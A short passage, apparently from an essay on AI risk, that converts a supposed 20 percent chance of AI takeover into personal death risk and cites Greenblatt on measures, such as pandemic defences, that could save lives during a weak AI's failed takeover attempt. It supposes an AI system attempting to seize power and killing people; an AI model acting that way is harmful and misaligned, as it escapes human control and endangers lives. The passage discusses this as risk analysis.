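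People need an honest estimate of their own risk, even if it wouldn't change what an AI safety researcher does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. If a takeover would kill 25 percent of people, that person's risk of dying in one is 5 percent. If it would kill 90 percent, the risk is 18 percent. Most people would consider either risk far too high, but someone with a fatal illness who hopes that advanced AI will find a cure might accept a 5 percent risk and refuse an 18 percent one.

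The cause of death also affects which measures would protect people. Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives without preventing an eventual takeover. For example, better defences against pandemics might save millions of people during a weak AI's failed takeover attempt, but they would not help if the oceans were boiling.
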